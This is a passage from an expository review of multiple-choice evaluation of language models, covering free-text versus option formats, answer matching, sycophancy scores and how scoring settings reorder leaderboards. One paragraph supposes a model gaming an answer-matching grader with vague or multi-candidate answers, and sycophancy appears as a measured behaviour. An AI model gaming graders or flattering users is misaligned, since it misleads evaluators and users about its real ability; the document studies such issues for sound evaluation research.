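None-of-the-above substitution still gives a model a list to choose from. Researchers can also remove the list, ask the question alone and grade the model's written answer. The model then has no letters or positions to prefer and no distractors to rule out. If it scores much lower than it did with the options, the difference shows how much the options helped.

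This comparison is difficult because researchers have to find questions that still make sense without options and a fair way to mark free answers.

### Which questions work without a list

Without its four options, the question "Which item belongs in a recycling bin?" has thousands of right answers instead of one. The MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell works better without options, but a model might answer "by facilitated diffusion", which is true but less specific than the answer the test-writer had in mind. The model could have judged how much detail to give if it had seen the GLUT4 option.

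Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, used a program to filter out unsuitable questions, namely those whose stems had phrases such as "which of the following" or broke off without a full stop or question mark. About 63% of the questions passed the filter in a group of benchmarks that includes ARC and CommonsenseQA, as did 7,130 of 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. A filter like this can't detect a question with several right answers. Chandak and colleagues asked people to check for that, and lost more than half of their questions.

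Marking the answers involves a similar trade-off. A program that compares text or numbers takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. A second language model can recognise a paraphrase, but the score then depends on how that model marks the answers.

### Options before, after or never

Raman and colleagues varied when a model sees the options. The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* that they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks, such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond, came with options. Others, such as the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, originally asked for free answers, and for most of these the researchers used distractors taken from the wrong answers of 60 open models. The main formats were:

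- **Never.** The model sees the question, reasons and writes a free answer.
- **Before reasoning.** The model sees the question and options together, reasons and picks an option.
- **After reasoning.** The model reasons to a free answer, then sees the options and picks the one that fits.
- **Options only.** The model sees the options without the question.

The third format resembles the two-stage prompting that Hanna and Feng tried as a remedy for order effects. One weakness is that reasoning models normally reason again once they see the options. Qwen3 models were an exception because the researchers could turn off reasoning for the second step.

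To compare scores with and without options, researchers have to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets a share A_FT of the questions right in free text. With k options it could guess on the rest, which would give it A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. The exploitation measure E is the amount by which its real multiple-choice score, A_MC, exceeds that:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, blind guessing on the 40% of questions it missed without options would add 10 points. The other 20 points of the 30-point gap need another explanation, and they are the value of E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

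In the 2025 paper, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. An earlier version gives 20 to 30 points. Raman and colleagues report an even larger gap for reasoning models, but that can't be true of all of them. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% right without options, so it could gain at most 23 points. With four options, its E could not exceed 0.17.

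This ceiling also complicates comparisons between models. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that did best without options had the least room to show a gap. The three models with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters, but that doesn't mean small reasoning models are better at using options.

### Using the list to check an answer

A model might gain from the options by working out a slightly wrong answer and picking the nearest one. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. For reasoning models, choosing the nearest option explained about 23% of these cases. It explained more for some ordinary models, such as Gemma-3-27B (59%) and Gemma-3-12B (86%).

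Options can also help in ways unrelated to clues in their wording. Suppose a question asks for a whole number x such that x³ + x = 30, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that can't solve the equation can still try each option and find that 27 + 3 = 30. Raman and colleagues had seen models do this kind of substitution in earlier work on a benchmark of economics problems.

A list of options also lets a model discover that it has made a mistake. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models typically solve a multiple-choice question freely first. If their answer isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. This could produce a large E without any flaw in the test. Suppose a model gets 60% right at the first attempt and its wrong answers never appear among the four options. If second attempts succeeded equally often, its score would rise to 84%, and guessing on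 the rest would bring it to 88%, for an E of 0.18. A real model would gain less, because the remaining questions are harder and distractors based on common errors would match some of its wrong answers, so it wouldn't notice those mistakes.

"Exploitation" is therefore a loaded word for what E measures. Checking an answer against the options is sensible in an exam, although a model's users rarely provide options.

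According to the lay summary of the ICML version, the wrong option a model picks is also often misleading about the mistake it made. Test-writers often design a wrong option to catch a particular error, so a teacher can learn something from a student's wrong choice. If a model picks an option only because its own answer is not listed, researchers can learn little from that choice about where its reasoning failed.

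### Options alone, and with the right answer missing

Raman and colleagues also tested how well models scored when they saw only the options, without the question. Every reasoning model beat every ordinary model in this format. Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest, scored 13 points above chance. The options were most informative on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where chance is 50%. Some ordinary models scored below chance, mainly on benchmarks that originally had no options.

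Harder distractors reduced this advantage for most models but did not remove it. After normalisation for chance, most ordinary models did worse on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's, though usually still better than guessing. Both Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models gained more from the MMLU-Pro options than ordinary models did from the easier MMLU ones.

In another version, the statement "No other option is correct" replaced the right answer on one question in k, where k is the number of options, and a random distractor on the others. A model that always chose this statement would score 1/k, the same as a blind guesser. When the models saw only the options, the average lead of reasoning models over ordinary ones shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3.

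Raman and colleagues take this as a sign that the lead depends partly on the right answer being present. But the reasoning models chose the new statement 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question. Choosing one option for more than half the items leaves a model fewer answers on which to beat chance, so the lead would have shrunk even if the right answer had always been present.

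The results with the question shown are more useful because they include how often a model picks the new statement when that statement is right and when it is wrong. The rates below follow from the paper's recall figures.

| Model | Chose it when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 44% | 12% |
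| Llama-3-70B | 46% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48% | 43% |

The three DeepSeek models can clearly detect when the right answer is missing, although they still fail to do so on 40% or more of those questions. Llama-3-70B can also detect it, even though it isn't a reasoning model. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, but it chose the statement equally often whether or not the right answer was missing. A reasoning model therefore doesn't necessarily detect missing answers.

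### How much of the gap comes from strict marking?

A marking program that rejects correct answers because of their form lowers the free-text score and makes the options look more helpful than they are. Raman and colleagues marked answers with a program rather than a language model. It rounds the reference answer to the number of decimal places in the model's answer and requires the two to be equal. If the answers aren't plain numbers, it tries to read both as mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent.

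This is reasonable for mathematics, apart from a few oddities. For example, the published code turns an answer of 3 into 3.0 before counting decimal places, so it marks 3 as wrong when the reference is 3.14, even though the rule described in the paper would accept it.

Answers in ordinary language are a bigger problem for automatic marking. The researchers left out questions they couldn't mark in free text, such as legal questions that ask for a ruling and a reason. Even so, a program that compares strings would treat "energy" and "a form of energy" as different answers, although a teacher would treat them as the same. In Hanna and Feng's study, GPT-4.1 mini scored about 35 points lower on MMLU when a program, instead of the model itself, matched its free answers to the options. That drop is as large as the gaps Raman and colleagues report for big models.

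Their study partly checks this. In the after-reasoning format, the model picks the option that matches its free-text answer, so a paraphrase can still count as correct. The researchers counted a question as right if the model answered it correctly either in free text or when picking the matching option. They subtracted this combined score from the model's score when it saw the options from the start, then subtracted how far its score from the options alone exceeded chance. For example, if chance is 25%, a model that scores 90% when it sees the options first, 65% on the combined score and 35% from the options alone would have (90 − 65) − (35 − 25) = 15 points left over.

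All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive remainder, so strict marking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the second step was unreliable for some models. After a correct free answer, Qwen2.5-32B picked a wrong option 67.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. A model that so often fails to match answers the program accepted will also fail to match some answers the program wrongly rejected, and those failures count toward the remainder.

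The gap is therefore more convincing for mathematics, where a program can recognise most right answers, than for general knowledge. Raman and colleagues pool the two in their headline figures, so it is hard to tell how large the gap would be with fairer marking.

### Does reasoning make models better at using options?

The title of Raman and colleagues' paper suggests that reasoning helps models exploit the answer options, but the 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning significantly raised accuracy in only 15 of 36 cases when models saw only the options. Both results can be right. Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself, with and without reasoning. Raman and colleagues compared one group of models (Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning, o3 and the DeepSeek-R1 family) with another (mainly Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2.5). These groups also differ in age, training data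 and general knowledge. A model that knows more science will guess more ARC answers correctly from the options, whether or not it reasons first.

Together, the studies suggest that much of the reasoning models' lead on options alone comes from how developers trained them, and less from the reasoning they do during the test. This is less certain because Raman and colleagues describe both reasoning and ordinary models as writing a chain of thought when they see the options first, but the prompt in their appendix for this format asks for a single letter. That may be a labelling error. If it isn't, the ordinary models answered at once while the reasoning models still reasoned, so the comparison mixes the effects of training with those of reasoning during the test.

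Choices-only tests also can't measure every advantage of reasoning. Without the question, a model can't substitute the options into an equation or detect that its own answer is missing. The Qwen3 results are more relevant because the same model reasoned either with the options or before it was given them. Its remaining advantage from having the options early was larger than that of any ordinary model. Raman and colleagues recommend that researchers separate reasoning from selection and report both scores. In their tests, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance if the model reasoned before it was given the options.

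### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues deal with the marking problem with a second language model, which is given the question, the reference answer and the free answer, and checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. They call this answer matching. In the more common method, LLM-as-a-judge, the second model is given no reference answer, so it needs enough knowledge of the subject to judge whether an answer is right.

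They first tested it on answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check these answers reliably, so the researchers knew which were right. They measured agreement with Scott's pi:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which two markers agree. P_e is the share expected by chance, based on how often the two markers, taken together, mark an answer right. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

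| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option, with no list shown | 0.07 |

Lucky guessing can't explain a pi as low as 0.26. If a model knew half the answers, guessed at random on the rest and was otherwise consistent, the pi between its multiple-choice and free-answer results would be about 0.75. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with the options and wrong without them.

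However, the comparison favours answer matching, because the matcher and the rule-based program both mark the same text, while the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt by the model. Even a second free-text attempt would not agree perfectly with the first.

When the model judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement, measured by pi, was only 0.43, so the two methods marked different sets of questions as correct. A method can therefore give the right average accuracy without reliably showing which questions a model can answer.

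The researchers needed human markers for questions in ordinary language. The markers graded 800 answers from four leading models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They had the reference answer, used web searches and calculators, and spent more than a minute on each response. They also judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. The researchers kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both markers said met these two conditions.

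On these questions, recent large models agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse. For the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors came from accepting answers that people had marked wrong.

The human markers also worked from the benchmark's reference answers, so their agreement can't reveal errors in them. If a reference answer is wrong, the matcher and the markers will both reject a model's correct answer.

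### Lower scores and different rankings

Scores on the filtered GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points without options, and the best models that Chandak and colleagues tested in 2025 reached only 60%. Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. A model that can answer 60% of the questions would gain 10 points by guessing among four options on the rest, which leaves at least 10 points unexplained. A model that can answer 40% would gain 15 points, which leaves as little as 5. These remainders are much smaller than the gaps in the Raman study suggest, although the two studies differ in models, questions and marking.

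The models' rankings changed too. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune such models for conversation, where people ask open questions. They got nearly the same rankings with three different matchers and saw no sign that a matcher favoured its own answers.

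Evaluating 17 models by answer matching also cost about the same in total as multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the matcher, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Models write longer answers to multiple-choice questions, partly because they start again when their first answer isn't among the options. Their shorter answers to questions without options make up for the small cost of running the matcher.

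The filtering limits how far these results apply. The researchers say that it removed more than half of the data and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics, where unique answers are more common. GPQA Diamond lost a smaller share, keeping 126 of its 198 questions. Models may rank differently in law or history than they do on the remaining questions. Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks such as translation, summarising or proving a theorem, where good answers can differ too much from any reference.

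Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could game the matcher. A model might give a vague answer, or list GLUT4, insulin and hexokinase together so that the matcher accepts one of them. A developer could also train a model, intentionally or not, to write answers that matchers tend to accept. The matcher's high agreement with people was measured on models that had no incentive to do this.

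### Safety questions in open form

Scores on knowledge tests nearly always fall when the options are removed, but scores on tests of how a model behaves can rise. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open form. Some items came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Others tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. MMLU and a small set of factual questions about AI served as comparisons. In the table, a higher score means a safer or more accurate answer.

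| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options affected sycophancy so differently across models that the top-ranked model changed from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 in open form.

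| Model | Multiple choice | Open form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

One possible reason, which Gringras mentions but did not test, is that a multiple-choice item shows the model the flattering answer, while in open form the model would have to write it. An open answer can also avoid taking sides. On 20 BBQ cases from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, all the open answers counted as safe, compared with 15 in multiple choice and 12 when Gringras asked the models to commit to an answer. Gringras selected these cases for their earlier results, so they aren't typical, but they suggest that some open answers count as safe because the model doesn't commit.

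The two formats also had different markers. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones. A lenient judge would raise the open scores, and judges without a reference answer erred mostly in that direction in the tests by Chandak and colleagues. Gringras found no lenient verdicts in a check of 30 BBQ answers, but another language model did the checking. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole procedure and does not claim that the models themselves became safer. (Claude Opus 4.6, which gained the most, was also the main model used to build the test software.)

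Three of the 50 MMLU questions were unsuitable for asking without options because their wording referred to the options. When Gringras removed them, the advantage of multiple choice in the models' direct answers fell from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Options can also disappear without the tester noticing. The main part of the study tested scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a model. One of them splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and has a last call combine the results. The calls in the middle rarely received the options, and accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras then gave every call the options on 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ items. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. TruthfulQA scores had risen in open form, so losing the options can raise or lower accuracy. In the scaffold, the last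 call still had to choose from a list, using the results of calls that had mostly run without it.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that it seems odd to test models with multiple-choice questions if people mostly ask them open ones. Multiple choice accounted for 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They estimate that only 7.2% of requests in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare given answers.

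They still argue for keeping multiple choice. Open-ended requests marked by people or models are closer to real use, but they are hard to extend to every subject that multiple choice now covers, and the marks are subjective, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Anyone can rerun the marking of a multiple-choice test and get the same result.

The argument about reproducibility has become weaker since it was made in February 2025. Chandak and colleagues showed a few months later that a matcher with a reference answer can be cheap to run, and researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open model so that the marking doesn't change. The argument about gaming still holds, because nobody has shown that matchers mark accurately when a model has been trained to score well with them.

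Balepur and colleagues recommend multiple choice for testing reading comprehension and knowledge of objective facts. It is also a realistic test for models whose job is to choose between given answers, such as those that judge other models' work or rank search results. Balepur and colleagues consider the format poor for testing whether a model can produce an answer, and for questions with several defensible answers. Other researchers have found that models are inconsistent between picking answers and writing them, so a model that picks a good answer may not be able to write one.

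Developers often train models on questions whose answers a program can check. Some convert multiple-choice questions to open form for this training so that the model can't earn rewards by guessing. Guo, Ge and colleagues object in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that this discards what a model could learn from expert-written distractors. Their objection is a reason to keep good distractors for training, but not necessarily for testing the trained model.

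Balepur and colleagues suggest two formats between plain multiple choice and an essay. One asks for a short answer without options, much as answer matching does. The other keeps the options but asks the model to justify its choice. A model that picked the car engine only because it doesn't belong in a kitchen would then get the answer right but fail on the explanation. A good argument for a wrong option could earn partial credit, which would help on questions where more than one answer is defensible. But marking explanations takes more judgment than matching a short answer and brings back some of the subjectivity that multiple choice avoids.

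Chandak and colleagues prefer open answers, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside the matched ones until researchers know how easily a model can get undeserved credit from a matcher. If a model did well only with the matcher, its matched score would be suspect.

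## Scoring settings, rankings and published scores

Several models changed places in the ranking when Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options. Smaller changes, such as reordering the options or extracting the model's answer differently, can also alter a ranking. This matters to anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between models.

### An early leaderboard experiment

Besides testing rare symbols, Alzahrani and colleagues ranked their eleven open models on MMLU after small changes to the test. The ordinary test compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Other versions either put every right answer at the same letter or left out the list of options and compared the likelihoods of the option texts. The table shows each model's rank, calculated from the published accuracies.

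| Model | Ordinary test | Key always at A | Key always at B | Options not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-70b | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Yi-6B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| phi-2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama-2-13b | 9 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
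| Llama-2-7b | 11 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

Alzahrani and colleagues report that models moved by up to eight places in the rankings, with Llama-2-7b-chat rising that far when the correct answer was at B. Their accuracies with the correct answer at A show that Llama-2-7b rose even further, from last place to first.

These are extreme cases, since no evaluator would put every right answer at A. When the researchers shuffled the options at random on the full benchmark, no model moved more than two places. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth when they shuffled the options on three selected subjects, but that test had only about 300 questions, so chance could account for part of the drop. Leaving out the list of options is a more realistic change, since that was the usual method for ARC-Challenge. It reversed the order of 13 of the 55 pairs of models. Minor changes to the prompt, such as ending it with "Correct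 Answer:" instead of "Answer:", had little effect on the ranking.

Yi-34B lost first place in only one column of the table, by 0.2 points. It normally led the second-place model by about eight points. Most changes in rank were further down, where several models scored within a few points of each other.

### When a two-point lead is too small

Yi-6B scored 61.1% on the ordinary test and Mistral-7B 59.6%, a lead of 1.6 points before rounding. When every right answer was at A, Yi-6B's lead grew to 10.3 points. Yi-6B led by 3.5 points when the right answers were all at B and by 2.7 when they were all at D, but Mistral-7B led by 5.3 when they were all at C. Moving the right answers could therefore change the difference between the two models by almost 16 points, about ten times the original lead.

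The same figures also show when such a lead is fairly safe. Averaged over the four positions, Yi-6B leads by 2.8 points, so it should stay ahead on a test with an evenly spread key. Suppose instead that a share c of the right answers is at C and the rest are spread evenly over the other letters. Yi-6B's average lead at those letters is 5.5 points, so its overall lead is

5.5(1 − c) − 5.3c

This reaches zero when c is about 51%. Few examination boards would produce such a key, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came close when it wrote questions without letters.

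### The first letter and the written answer

A program that takes the most probable letter at the start of a model's reply may record a different answer from the one the model would write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two answers on MMLU for six chat models, and *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison for four models, including Gemma-7B. Both studies told the models to reply with a single letter.

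| Model | Questions where the two answers differ | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

*Look at the Text* gives 43.1% for Llama-2-7b-chat's written answers. The mismatch arises because a chat model may open with "Sure!" or, in Gemma's case, by repeating "Answer:". The program then compares the probabilities of four letters that the model was not going to write next. Reading a later token helped only slightly for Gemma and the Llama models.

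Gemma ranks last of these six models when scored by first letter but fourth when scored by written answer, while the other five keep their order. Mistral's and Mixtral's first letters and written answers differ on about a tenth of the questions, but accuracy barely changes because the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

Written answers were also steadier when the researchers shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* measures this with entropy, which is 0 if a model always picks the same content and 2 if it spreads its choices evenly over four options. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 when scored by first letter and 0.56 when scored by written answer. Llama-2-7b-chat's was 1.04 and 0.68, while Mistral's was 0.52 with both methods. For Gemma and Llama-2-7b-chat, written answers had less selection bias than first letters corrected with Zheng and colleagues' PriDe method. Some of the bias in older first-letter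 studies may therefore come from how researchers read the answer, and users of the model would not see that part of the bias.

Scoring written answers doesn't necessarily measure knowledge better than the first-letter method. Llama-2-7b-chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there. The first-letter method records a choice even when the written answer is a refusal.

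### Do newer models have the same mismatch?

On ordinary questions, a few newer models seem to choose the same option whether they are scored by their written answer or by their most probable letter. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 240 reading-comprehension questions with a short note in place of the full passage. Whenever a program could find a letter in the written answer, that letter matched the most probable one. These models have only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for every current model. Small details of scoring still mattered, since counting a space before the letter as part of the answer changed the selected option on about 2% to 4% of questions.

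The mismatch recurred with a more complicated prompt. Guo and colleagues quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to predict how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was A, B, C or D, because it had started to answer the quoted question. The scoring program scored only the five numbers, so it still produced a forecast.

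On average across the three models, those forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. They improved when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much probability falls on the permitted answers before trusting a score, and here it was almost zero. The same check would flag the problem in Hugging Face's example, where the model was about to write "Zygote".

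This could also affect programs that use a model to mark answers. In OpenCompass, a collection of evaluation software, 27 of 131 set-ups for such markers quote a question with lettered options and then read the first A or B in the marker's reply. Guo and colleagues count these set-ups as having the same design, but the count doesn't prove that they give wrong marks.

### Finding the answer in a long reply

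A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, and evaluators can mark a right answer wrong if they fail to find it in the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes such inconsistencies in how researchers evaluate multiple-choice answers.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, measured the effect on five open reasoning models that answered MMLU questions. A reply might put the letter in a box, give the text of the option without its letter, or propose several answers before settling on one. The researchers tried several extraction rules and counted a reply as wrong if a rule found nothing. The order of the three Qwen3 models depended on the rule:

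| How the program finds the answer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase such as "answer is X" | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B |
| More variants of that phrase | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
| An option letter near the end | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
| Asking the model again for a short answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |

The last row shows the method Jo and colleagues propose. They give the model the question and its own reasoning, add "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. Compared with the best rule, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% to 87.1% and Qwen3-14B's from 83.8% to 85.0%.

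Jo and colleagues cite the largest model's move to first place as evidence for their method. This is weak evidence, because it assumes that the largest model is the best, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. Their check of 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed is more convincing, as the new method matched human readers far more often than the rules did. But some of the gain may come from the extra request. Between 3% and 7% of the replies reached the length limit before the model had finished reasoning, and the extra request gives the model another chance to answer those questions.

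A rule can also work better for some models than others. Nowak and colleagues found that their main rule worked on more than 95% of replies from most models, but on only 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models, often because spaces were missing. They used fallback rules for the rest, without which they would have lost a fifth or more of those two models' answers.

Some evaluators now use a language model to extract the answer letter from each reply. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a process that applies text rules first and then GPT-4o mini. If their results differ, GPT-4o mini's answer counts.

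### One test, 26 settings

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) studied option order, prompt format and scoring method together. A harness is the program that gives a model the questions and scores its answers. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 questions, 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA.

Parupudi used 26 scoring settings. Twenty-four of them combined six option orders with four prompts, in which the model wrote a letter or a number. The other two left out the list of options and compared the likelihoods of the options, corrected for length. The reference setting used lettered options in their original order and took the model's written answer.

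| Model | Reference score | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 39.5% | 60.8% |

The choice of setting could change which model came first. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 settings, Qwen3-14B in eight, and Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral in one each. Llama and Mixtral came first only when the program compared likelihoods, Llama by one question and Mixtral by three.

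With two of the lettered prompts, Gemma came first in all twelve settings. Qwen3-14B came first in all six settings with numbered options, by at least 91 questions. With the remaining prompt, the winner depended only on option order. Gemma came first in four orders and Qwen3-14B in two, but the two models were almost tied. Gemma's score ranged from 22 questions below Qwen3-14B's to 27 above (−0.6 to +0.7 points), so none of the six orders would have reversed a two-point lead.

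Parupudi also counted how many questions each model got right under every variant of one setting while the other settings stayed at the reference. On average, the models got about 75% of questions right in the reference setting, 60% in all six option orders, 40% with all four prompts, and 31% with all three scoring methods (the written answer and the two likelihood versions). By this measure, the scoring method mattered most and option order least.

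### Which questions decide the ranking?

To find which questions produced these changes, Parupudi recorded whether each model got each question right in each setting. A question is stable for a model if the model is right in all 26 settings or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. Parupudi then calculated how much of the gap between each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking came from questions stable for both.

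One of the eleven pairs of neighbouring models was tied, and in the other ten, fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap. On the questions that were stable for both models, five pairs had identical results and four differed on a single question. Parupudi concludes that the stable questions don't support the order of neighbouring models, although the models may still differ in ability.

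The fragile questions' 95.7% share of the gap is what one would expect if every question contributed equally. Only 72 to 336 questions were stable for both models in a pair. For the ten pairs with a gap, the average was 154 questions, or 4.2% of the test, so the fragile questions make up the other 95.8%. Pooling the pairs raises their share of the gap to 99.7%. But questions that two models always get right or always get wrong are probably very easy or very hard, so they would rarely separate neighbouring models under any method.

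The requirement is also very strict. Gemma 4 31B scored 30.6% in its worst setting, so it can't have got more than 30.6% of the questions right in all 26. One unsuitable prompt can make most of a test fragile. How often a pair changes order is a more useful measure:

| Higher in the reference ranking | Lower in the reference ranking | Lead in points | Questions stable for both | Settings that reverse the order |
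|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 75 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 158 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 72 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 336 | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 230 | 0 |

Parupudi attributes the order of Llama 3.2 3B and Mixtral to the settings because the two models tie on the stable questions, but Llama didn't beat Mixtral in any of the 26 settings. The first and fourth rows are better evidence that the settings can determine a ranking.

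Some of the score changes probably reflect format more than knowledge. Models could write at most eight tokens, and a reply without a recognisable letter or number counted as wrong. The best score was 89% with lettered options and 63% with numbered ones. Zheng and colleagues saw a much smaller drop when they replaced letters with numbers for gpt-3.5-turbo. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. The token limit also kept models from writing out their reasoning, so the results don't show how much the settings matter for models that reason before answering.

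Shortening a benchmark made the top-ranked model depend more on the scoring settings. With 100 randomly chosen questions, an average of 5.1 different models came first in at least one setting, compared with four on the full test. Choosing the 100 questions that best separate strong models from weak ones raised the average to 5.7.

### A score near the ceiling

OpenAI was still reporting multiple-choice results for its most advanced model in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond, or about 190 of the 198 questions.

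Such a percentage doesn't show how the evaluator ran the test. Parupudi notes that papers often don't state whether evaluators read written answers or compared likelihoods. Jo and colleagues suspect that undisclosed extraction rules explain some of the differences between published scores and attempts to reproduce them. On GPQA Diamond, each answer that a program fails to find lowers the score by half a percentage point.

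The 96% would be more informative alongside Astra's accuracy on the same questions with the options reordered, with the options alone, and with no options. A 96% score in one order doesn't guarantee 96% in the others. But if Astra also averaged 96% over all four rotations, it would make about 32 errors in 792 attempts. At most 32 questions, or 16%, could then be answered wrongly in one or more rotations, and the position gap could not exceed 16 points. At 70% accuracy, the errors could be spread over every question, so the same calculation would set no limit.

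The score is much weaker evidence about the other two results. Correcting 96% for blind guessing gives 94.7%, but Astra may also have used the options to notice and correct mistakes. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested on GPQA Diamond scored much lower without options, but Astra is much newer, so those results can't be used to predict its score without them.

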